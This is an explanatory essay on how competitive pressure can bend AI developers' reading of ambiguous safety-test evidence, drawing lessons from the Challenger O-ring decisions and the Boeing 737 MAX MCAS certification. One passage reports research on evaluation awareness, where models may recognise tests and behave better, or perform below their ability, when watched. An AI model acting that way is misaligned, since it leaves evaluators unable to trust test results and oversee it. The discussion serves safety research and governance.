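# Commercial and competitive pressure on how AI developers interpret ambiguous safety evidence

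## How safety evidence becomes a release decision, and where pressure can enter

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), train some of the world's most capable AI models. Before they release a new model, their staff test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems or do other large-scale harm. Each company then interprets the results largely by itself, and an interpretation that delays the release costs it revenue and gives rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. This pressure matters little when the results are clear, but they are often ambiguous, meaning that they fit both the view that the model is safe enough and the view that it is not. A few people with a stake in the answer then have to judge.

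Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that by March 2026 eleven other companies had followed and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on the frameworks for their own rules.

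### From test to release

A developer starts by setting capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known weapon, beyond what 2021 tools offered. It counts as Critical if, for instance, it lets an expert develop a new and highly dangerous weapon. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

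Next, every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a risk threshold. Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that should affect their interpretation, and send it to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for slower work such as expert probing or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report describes the safeguards (training the model to refuse, monitoring its users, restricting access), and the panel judges whether they reduce the risk enough.

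The panel only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision to release and can do so without the panel. The company's leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse the release decision. Since May 2026 a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has set out how the company meets Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the older framework was still the foundation of its approach.

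Anthropic divides the work differently. It publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with each new model. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the catastrophic risk from its models. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release.

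### Why careful readers disagree

Developers cannot let novices make a weapon to test whether a model helps them, so they measure proxies, such as how well the model answers questions about laboratory problems, and infer the rest. OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not show that it has. For example, a model that fails basic questions about growing a microbe is unlikely to guide a beginner through the work, but one that answers them all might or might not be able to. So as models improve and pass the easier tests, developers lose their grounds for ruling out danger, but the results do not prove that the models are dangerous.

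Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, calls this the "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and gives an example from the company. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

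Elicitation adds a second uncertainty. It means everything testers do to get a model to show its full ability, such as writing better prompts, adding tools, and training a version not to refuse. OpenAI does all of these and still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people outside the company will keep finding better methods after release. The test doesn't measure how far above that bound the model's true ability lies.

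The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Safety benchmarks assume that behaviour under test is a good guide to behaviour in use, which *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls a "silent assumption". *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this kind of recognition, notes that a model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because it works out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated. Such remarks may matter less than they seem to, though. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models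 behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested.

Suppose a developer has a test of 200 questions on laboratory troubleshooting and has decided in advance that a score of 80 per cent signals danger. The new model scores 76. The previous model scored 61 and has been in public use for eight months with no known incident. An engineer spends two days improving the new model's prompts and tools, and its score on a sample of the questions rises by five points. In a few transcripts, the model writes that the question looks like an exam.

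One reader concludes that the model has not reached the threshold. It scored below a line that the company set before anyone had seen the result, and that line was already cautious because written questions are much easier than laboratory work. A second reader concludes that nobody can rule out that the model has reached the threshold. With only 200 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 82, which includes the line. Two days of effort raised the score by five points, and a determined user could spend months. The model may also be performing below its ability because it detects that it is being tested.

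Both readers have their facts right, but they disagree about how much harder the real work is than the test and how much ability the test missed. The test measures neither. A laboratory study with novices would help, but it would take ten weeks and the launch is three weeks away.

What happens now depends on whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to proceed or those who want to stop. The first reader barely needs an argument if the launch goes ahead unless someone demonstrates danger, while the second has the easier job if it waits until someone demonstrates safety. OpenAI's documents allow either default. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory panel may take scores below the line as sufficient and recommend no further action. In the later document, OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence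 that they had crossed it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company did so again in August 2026, when early tests of a model called Astra did not settle whether it had Critical ability in cybersecurity. The company tightened its security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

### Two ways pressure can bend a reading

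Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because no disaster follows. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies four mechanisms from the research on organisational failure to AI companies.

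Production pressure is pressure from schedules, money and competitors to keep delivering. It makes safety work seem like an obstacle, and over time it shifts the burden of proof to whoever is urging caution. In the invented company, it comes from the launch date three weeks away.

False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The first reader might well mention those eight quiet months, but they involved a weaker model and are poor evidence about what a stronger one can do.

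Structural secrecy occurs when the division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from the people who decide, without anyone hiding it. The engineer's five extra points could easily stay in a team's working notes while the chief executive reads a summary with one line on the subject: "76, below threshold."

Independent oversight erodes when the people who should check an organisation grow so close to it that they stop judging it for themselves. Barkett and colleagues think this may be the most advanced of the four mechanisms in AI, because developers themselves define, run and enforce most of the evaluations meant to constrain them.

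Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, which found this kind of normalization in every one of those industries. This makes it implausible that AI companies are immune, but it does not establish that normalization is under way in any of them. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the public record on AI developers is consistent both with normalization and with organisations learning and adapting under difficult conditions.

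Motivated reasoning, a different fault, means judging evidence more or less strictly depending on whether its conclusion is welcome. Psychologists have produced it in experiments. The chief executive of the invented company would be reasoning this way if they asked a second team to replicate the engineer's five-point gain but never asked anyone to replicate the original 76. Asking for a replication is reasonable, but here only the unwelcome result is held to that standard.

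Normalization develops over many decisions in an organisation. By the tenth release, a newcomer could apply the company's standard impartially and still be too lenient, because the standard has loosened. Motivated reasoning occurs within a single judgement, so it can affect even a company's first release, when there is no precedent to drift from. The two probably reinforce each other, since one generous reading of the evidence becomes a precedent for the next.

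### What the cost of delay may properly change

A developer can reasonably consider the disadvantages of waiting when deciding what to do, but they should not affect its estimate of how probable harm is.

Competitive pressure can change a company's release decision without changing its estimate of the risk. Let *p* be the probability that releasing now causes a serious harm that waiting would prevent, *L* the size of that harm and *C* the cost of waiting. In this simplified model, waiting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose *p* is 5 per cent, *L* is 1,000 units and *C* is 30. The expected harm is 50, so the company waits. Then a rival announces a launch, which raises the cost of waiting to 80, and the company releases even though its estimate of the expected harm is still 50. Because the trade-off is explicit, people can object to it, not least on the grounds that the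 company bears most of *C* while strangers bear most of *L*.

Now suppose that after the rival's announcement the estimate of *p* falls to 2 per cent, though nobody has run a new test or found a flaw in an old one. The expected harm is now 20, which is below even the original cost of waiting. Release looks right whatever the rival does, so the record no longer shows a commercial reason for it. Pressure has distorted the reading of the evidence, in the sense that the same people would have drawn a higher estimate of the risk from the same evidence if delay had cost little.

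How long to keep testing and how much proof to require before acting are also decisions, so the downsides of delay can legitimately affect them, provided the developer presents them as decisions. A rival's release can also be relevant. If an equally dangerous model is already in wide use, one more may add less harm, although the rival's release doesn't change what the new model can do.

Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to give an overall risk assessment and, separately, to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. This separation between belief and decision is hard to maintain in practice. Under the company's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to make the declaration. Karnofsky writes that risk assessment at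 the company felt "subject to distortive pressure". The remark supported a policy revision that Karnofsky was defending, so it deserves some caution. But Karnofsky worked on those assessments, and this is an awkward admission to make about one's own employer. The remark is good evidence that the pressure existed, though not that any particular finding was wrong.

All of this can happen in good faith. Barkett and colleagues write that normalization of deviance "does not require villains". The people who approved the *Challenger* launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Researchers contrast them with the "amoral calculator", who knows the risk and takes it anyway. An investigator might later find the calculator's honest estimate in a memo, but someone whose estimate has itself shifted has no such memo and will truthfully deny having traded safety for speed. The outcome doesn't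 settle whether the evidence was read fairly either, because it also depends on luck.

An outsider therefore has to rely on indirect signs, and can check five things in the public record. The first is whether the developer's framework lets its safeguards depend on what rivals do. The second is whether revisions to the framework followed new safety information or competitors' moves. The third is whether the release schedule left time for an unwelcome result to change anything. The fourth is how the developer reasoned from the evidence, especially whether it treated a failure to find danger as a demonstration of safety. The fifth is who else read the evidence, including outside reviewers and staff who disagreed, and what they concluded.

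## Challenger: how O-ring damage came to be accepted

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, collected the memos, test results and review charts behind the launch and questioned the people who had written them. Outsiders can use these papers to trace how the joint's safety was judged over the more than eight years between the first odd test result and the accident.

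### What the seals had to do

Each booster was a stack of four steel cases packed with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each "field joint" between the cases, and another pair sealed the joint that held the nozzle on. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. The designers expected the rising pressure at ignition to push the putty into the joint, compress the air behind it and force the first ring, the primary, tightly into the gap between the metal parts. The secondary was meant to seal the joint if the primary failed.

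NASA's 1977 rules for the shuttle required almost every system to be "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end safely after one failure in that system. The design did not allow for burnt seals. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found in *An Accident Rooted in History* that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

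In 1977, four years before the first flight, Thiokol filled a test case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its analysis had predicted that the joint would close under pressure, but the joint bent open by about a twentieth of an inch, relieving the compression the O-rings needed to seal. Thiokol thought this would cause no significant problem. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design alone was unacceptable, then drafted two more memos, in 1978 and 1979, for a superior to sign. The 1978 memo warned of "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

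In 1982 further tests convinced Marshall's managers that they could not count on the secondary O-ring once the joint had opened. NASA reclassified the joint from a part with a backup to one whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The joint now broke the fail-safe rule, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next flight. Two NASA officials told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this. Many managers still believed that the secondary O-ring would work except when the parts fit badly, and they kept citing it as a reason to fly.

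### Fourteen flights with scorched seals

After a flight, ships recovered the boosters and Thiokol took them apart. Before each launch, NASA held a series of reviews, ending with one at headquarters. On 14 of the 24 shuttle flights before the accident, hot gas reached at least one O-ring in a field or nozzle joint. The rings were clean after nine flights, and the boosters from the remaining flight sank. The table, drawn from the commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, shows the damage and how reviewers interpreted it.

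| Flight | Damage (depth of erosion in inches) | Treatment in later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, Nov 1981 | Field joint 0.053 | No mention before the next flight |
| STS-6, Apr 1983 | Heat on both nozzle joints, no erosion | No mention before the next flight |
| 41-B, Feb 1984 | Field joint 0.040, nozzle 0.039 | "Acceptable" erosion |
| 41-C, Apr 1984 | Nozzle 0.034, heat on a field joint | Discussion at a junior review, none at headquarters |
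| 41-D, Aug 1984 | Field joint 0.028, nozzle 0.046, first soot past a primary ring | "Allowable" erosion |
| 51-C, Jan 1985 | Two field joints, 0.010 and 0.038, with soot past both primaries; first heat on a secondary ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-D, Apr 1985 | Nozzles 0.068 and 0.011 | No mention in any review |
| 51-B, Apr 1985 | Nozzle 0.171, and 0.032 on the secondary ring behind it | "Closed" after a change to the leak check |
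| 51-G, June 1985 | Nozzles 0.023 and 0.013, soot past both | No mention in any review |
| 51-F, July 1985 | Heat on a nozzle joint, no erosion | A note that there was no damage |
| 51-I, Aug 1985 | Nozzle 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, Oct 1985 | Nozzle 0.075, soot past two field-joint primaries | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, Nov 1985 | Nozzles 0.039 and 0.017, soot past one | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
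| 61-C, Jan 1986 | Field joint 0.004, nozzle 0.011, soot past the other nozzle ring | "No 61-C flight anomalies", three days after launch |

The erosion on STS-2 remained the deepest in any field joint until the accident, yet nobody raised it before STS-3 flew. Reviewers first discussed erosion properly after 41-B. Thiokol blamed jets of hot gas passing through holes in the putty and calculated that a jet could erode at most 0.090 inch of an O-ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed at three times the motor's pressure. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, presented this argument to headquarters, which agreed to keep flying. The original design had allowed for no erosion, but some was now permitted, with a margin of about 5 per cent between the predicted worst case and the tested limit.

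Later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal. Officials began to speak of a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a test ring fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to the term. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compares the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. Feynman also distrusted the calculated maximum. Thiokol had based it on a curve fitted to test results that were sometimes double or half what the curve predicted, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising.

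NASA's own leak test was part of the cause. Before launch, workers pumped air between the two rings to make sure that they sealed, and from flight 41-B onwards they tested the field joints at 200 pounds per square inch instead of 50 or 100. The higher pressure stopped the putty from hiding a faulty ring, but it also blew more holes in the putty, a side effect that both NASA and Thiokol knew about and accepted. Hot gas had reached a field-joint ring on one of the eight earlier flights that NASA could inspect, and it reached one on six of the next fifteen.

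In June 1985 inspectors found that a primary ring in a nozzle joint from flight 51-B had lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The ring had never sealed. Mulloy's team concluded that a leak check at the old, lower pressure had failed to detect a bad ring, raised the pressure for that joint too, and told headquarters that the problem was closed. That diagnosis may well have been right for that ring, but the calculation had assumed that primary rings always seal, and managers were still relying on it for the field joints. When Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, raised this with Mulloy, he replied that the field joints already had the higher-pressure check.

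From then on, reviewers mostly compared new erosion with old erosion. Each safe return added to the "experience base", so reviewers came to accept more damage as normal. Another commissioner suggested to Mulloy that the limit on acceptable damage had risen along with the damage itself. Mulloy agreed, referring to the ring that never sealed.

### What 24 safe returns could prove

A run of 24 safe flights is weak evidence of low risk. If each flight has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is still about 79 per cent. At 1 in 25, it is about 38 per cent. The shuttle's record was evidence against a very high risk, but it couldn't show whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

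When Feynman asked about the chance of losing a shuttle, working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied one loss in about 300 years of daily launches. For failure of the main engines alone, Marshall's engineers estimated 1 in 300 and the NASA management above them 1 in 100,000. NASA had a more direct guide, because its range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25, though this included early flights of new designs. Feynman thought a mature rocket built with special care might do a little better than 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that these rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be. The shuttle programme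 ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

NASA also loosened its standards for the main engines. Inspectors found cracked turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA's earlier rule had required two test samples to run without failure for twice as long as a part would be allowed to fly. NASA now set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the point at which it had seen cracks. It could still claim that no blade had failed, because it counted a blade as failed only if it had broken completely. Feynman accepted that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly, but doubted that anyone knew they did.

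### The call on 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F, on 51-C, the flight with the worst soot. The engineers drew up charts, some by hand, and presented them to Marshall's managers in a conference call at 8:45 that evening, Florida time. The commission published the participants' testimony in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*.

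Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's specialist on the seals, argued that cold would slow the primary ring. Cold hardens rubber, and he likened the difference to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring sealed late, the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary ring to seal. Thiokol had tested the effect of cold in 1985 by squeezing O-rings between metal plates and moving the plates apart as the joint would. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

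Marshall's managers attacked the recommendation. Somebody on the line pointed out that soot had also got past the O-rings on 61-A, which launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot on 51-C was far worse, but he had no numbers when pressed for them. The engineers had been trying to get more data on cold rubber since October. Mulloy said that the case for flying already assumed that only the primary O-ring would work, and cited two tests, done on a laboratory rig rather than a real joint, in which an O-ring had sealed quickly enough at 30°F. He objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joints and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. With such a limit, he said, the shuttle might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against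 the contractor's advice.

Some of this was fair. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, argued against the launch that night, but even he could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit. He couldn't understand flying below 40°F, which he took to be the lowest temperature for which the motor was qualified. Mulloy read the 40°F requirement as applying only to the average temperature of the fuel. Even if the managers had refuted the case for a 53°F limit, they would not have shown that the joint was safe at 31°F, its temperature at launch.

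Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the danger again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the primary O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary didn't. When they read this out at about eleven o'clock, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

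Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, the roles switched: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He did not notice the change until several days later. Barkett and colleagues attribute the switch to pressure from a launch schedule that had already slipped several times. The engineers could never have met the new standard of proof. As Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearing, five of the joints held even on the flight that killed the crew, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. Boisjoly could honestly have offered only a probability, and he lacked the data to estimate it.

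The dispute went no further up the launch chain. Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the weather facing the recovery ships. He didn't mention the O-rings because he considered the matter settled at his level. The launch director said afterwards that he would not have launched if he had known about the dispute.

### The flights left off the chart

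The argument from 61-A, that soot at 75°F showed temperature wasn't the cause, rested on an incomplete comparison. The managers looked only at the seven flights with damaged field-joint O-rings, which had launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest flight had the most damaged rings and the warmest had the second most, so on a graph the points formed a U with no clear trend. In *Challenger*, Cherry reprints the introduction to a 1989 paper on this graph by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. They explain that people left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights held no information about temperature.

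The flights without damage held most of the evidence about temperature. All sixteen flights that returned with clean field joints had launched at 66°F or above. Damage had occurred on all four flights below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 above it. (The commission gives three of 20 because it counts the flight whose boosters sank.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

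Cold flights had O-ring damage more often even among the fifteen flown after the leak check changed, so that change does not explain the pattern. All four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the eleven warm ones, a split that chance would produce about once in 90 tries. This comparison benefits from hindsight, because we now know to single out temperature from several suspected causes, including the putty. But Thiokol had named cold as a factor in February 1985, and the commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA ever ran the comparison.

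Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the 23 inspected flights to estimate how the chance of damage rose as temperature fell, and then estimated how likely damage was to become a complete failure. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at at least 13 per cent at 31°F, compared with roughly 2 per cent at 60°F. The 31°F figure is shaky because it extends a curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. That uncertainty supports the engineers' recommendation to stay within the range of past flights, which they made because nobody knew what happened outside it.

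### Did the managers know what they were trading?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan argues that engineers and managers together came to believe, one flight at a time, that the joint was an acceptable risk. By January 1986, launching fitted their rules and their shared reading of the evidence. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules under pressure, and the waivers looked like proof of this until she learned that they were a routine NASA procedure.

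Good evidence supports this. The engineers had shared the belief for years. In August 1985 Thiokol briefed headquarters in detail on the erosion and concluded that it was safe to keep flying while a repair went ahead. Boisjoly told the commission that he had also been comfortable flying in normal conditions, because tests showed that the rings kept contact in the first fraction of a second. The managers were also willing to delay a launch. On the day of the call they had cancelled one because of high crosswinds, a danger that their rules recognised.

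The rival view is that managers knowingly put the schedule ahead of safety. The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded in 1986 that NASA's push for 24 flights a year had created pressure that contributed to unsafe launches. The presidential commission found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan emphasises culture when she should emphasise power, because the engineers saw the danger and people with more authority overruled them.

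Perrow's objection fits the final night better than Vaughan's account does, because by then Boisjoly and Thompson plainly did not share the managers' belief. But the engineers largely agreed with the gradual acceptance of O-ring damage between 1981 and 1985, and the managers' decision to overrule them doesn't show that the managers secretly agreed with them. The commission quotes no document in which a manager who approved the launch privately rated the danger as high. The managers later testified that they thought it safe, but that testimony is self-serving and therefore weak evidence. Commercial pressure could also favour fixing the seals. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned that Thiokol might lose the contract to a competitor if it failed to do so.

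The loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 strengthened Vaughan's case. Foam from the fuel tank struck the left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam had come loose on most flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. In the National Academy of Engineering's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (2004), an outside risk analyst recalls that the head of NASA's mission-safety office and some astronauts had expressed worry about the heat shield's tiles after *Challenger*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers who wanted photographs of the wing in orbit had to prove there was a danger before managers would act. The character of the managers in 1986 does not easily explain why different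 people made the same mistakes 17 years later.

### Signs visible before the accident

In November 1980, before the shuttle had flown, NASA's list of critical parts contained a contradiction. NASA coded the joint as having a backup, but acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal at high pressure.

By February 1985, Mulloy had taken an 18-page analysis of flight 51-C to a Marshall review. Its conclusion was that cold had made the leak more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. The headquarters version of the briefing was a one-page chart that described the risk as acceptable and left out temperature.

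Work on the repair was also falling behind as flights continued. In April 1984 headquarters had ordered a review of the seals, due by the end of May. The final response came in August 1985, nine flights later. That October, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager working on the repair, began a progress report with the word "HELP!"

After 51-B, Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. By NASA's definition, the constraint should have held until someone fixed the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. In December 1985 Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a repair. The commission later asked Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, why he wanted the problem closed, and he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's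 staff marked the problem closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

Aldrich might have learned all this from a separate log of flight anomalies, which every project had to send to his office. But Marshall had stopped counting O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared there. The astronauts had not heard about the missing backup either, and after the accident John Young, who headed their office, called it "the secret seal".

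## The 737 MAX: how an assumption about pilots survived contrary evidence

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had assumed that pilots would deal with such a malfunction in about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

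The fullest account of that result is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it. Their judgements are harsh, but they quote the internal documents at length.

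### A rival's aeroplane and a promise about training

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that were expected to burn up to 15 per cent less fuel. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner division told staff that Boeing would probably respond with an entirely new aeroplane towards the end of the decade. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August 2011 Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines instead. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

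Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. The FAA decides how much training a new model requires. Boeing's target was "Level B", which meant at most 16 hours of computer-based lessons. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 on firm order and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have reduced those earnings by about 7 or 8 per cent.

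In July 2014, two years before the FAA ruled on the question, Boeing announced in a press release that 737 pilots would not need a simulator course. After that, any evidence that they did need one would embarrass the company as well as cost it money. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, had already listed MCAS among the threats to the training target in May 2013.

### What MCAS did

Boeing developed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because of the MAX's new engines. They were too large to hang under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. When the nose was already high, engine thrust now tended to push it higher still, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Pilots also noticed that the control column resisted less as they pulled it back during a tight, high-speed test turn, whereas FAA rules require a smooth feel.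 Boeing considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so repeatedly. To stop it for good, the pilots had to work out what was happening and flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

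Such sensors fail fairly often because they stick out near the nose, where birds and airport equipment hit them. Bloomberg, cited by the committee, counted at least 140 cases of sensor damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s.

Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March Teal and the head of the MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

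Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the KC-46, its refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could switch it off just by pulling back on the stick.

### Four seconds or ten

Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a "catastrophic" condition, which normally means the loss of the aircraft. A design that depends on one part is easier to justify under a less severe rating, such as "hazardous". Whether MCAS could rely on one sensor therefore depended on how severe a false activation would be, which in turn depended on how quickly pilots would react.

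Boeing assumed that a false activation would look to pilots like a runaway stabiliser, a failure they already trained for. FAA guidance presumed that they would recognise a runaway and correct it within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which aviation authorities from several countries examined the certification, found no studies to support this guidance and noted that pilots can take much longer in real accidents (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

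Boeing had some evidence of its own from simulator sessions in which the stabiliser had run away during a tight turn. On 1 November 2012 an engineer emailed two test pilots about these recent sessions. One pilot, working closely with a colleague, had reacted in about four seconds. The other had taken more than ten to reach the cut-off switches and had found the result catastrophic, because by then nobody could stop the aeroplane from gaining too much speed. The engineer asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots fast enough to justify the hazardous rating. The alternative was to raise it to catastrophic, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

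That was the right question, but two pilots were too few to answer it. If one pilot in a sample of two is slow, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of slow pilots runs from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one pilot in a hundred would be slow, Boeing would have needed to test about 300 pilots, all of them fast. A defender of the hazardous rating could fairly reply that runaway stabilisers were a standard part of training, that the regulator itself used four seconds, and that the slow pilot had had less help from a colleague, but none of this established that ordinary crews would react quickly enough.

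Boeing kept the hazardous rating. Starting in July 2015, it described the sessions in an internal document on the requirements for MCAS, which went through six versions up to June 2018 with almost no change in wording. The document called four seconds the "typical" reaction time and more than ten seconds a "slow reaction time scenario". The engineers had results from only two pilots, so they could as easily have called more than ten seconds typical.

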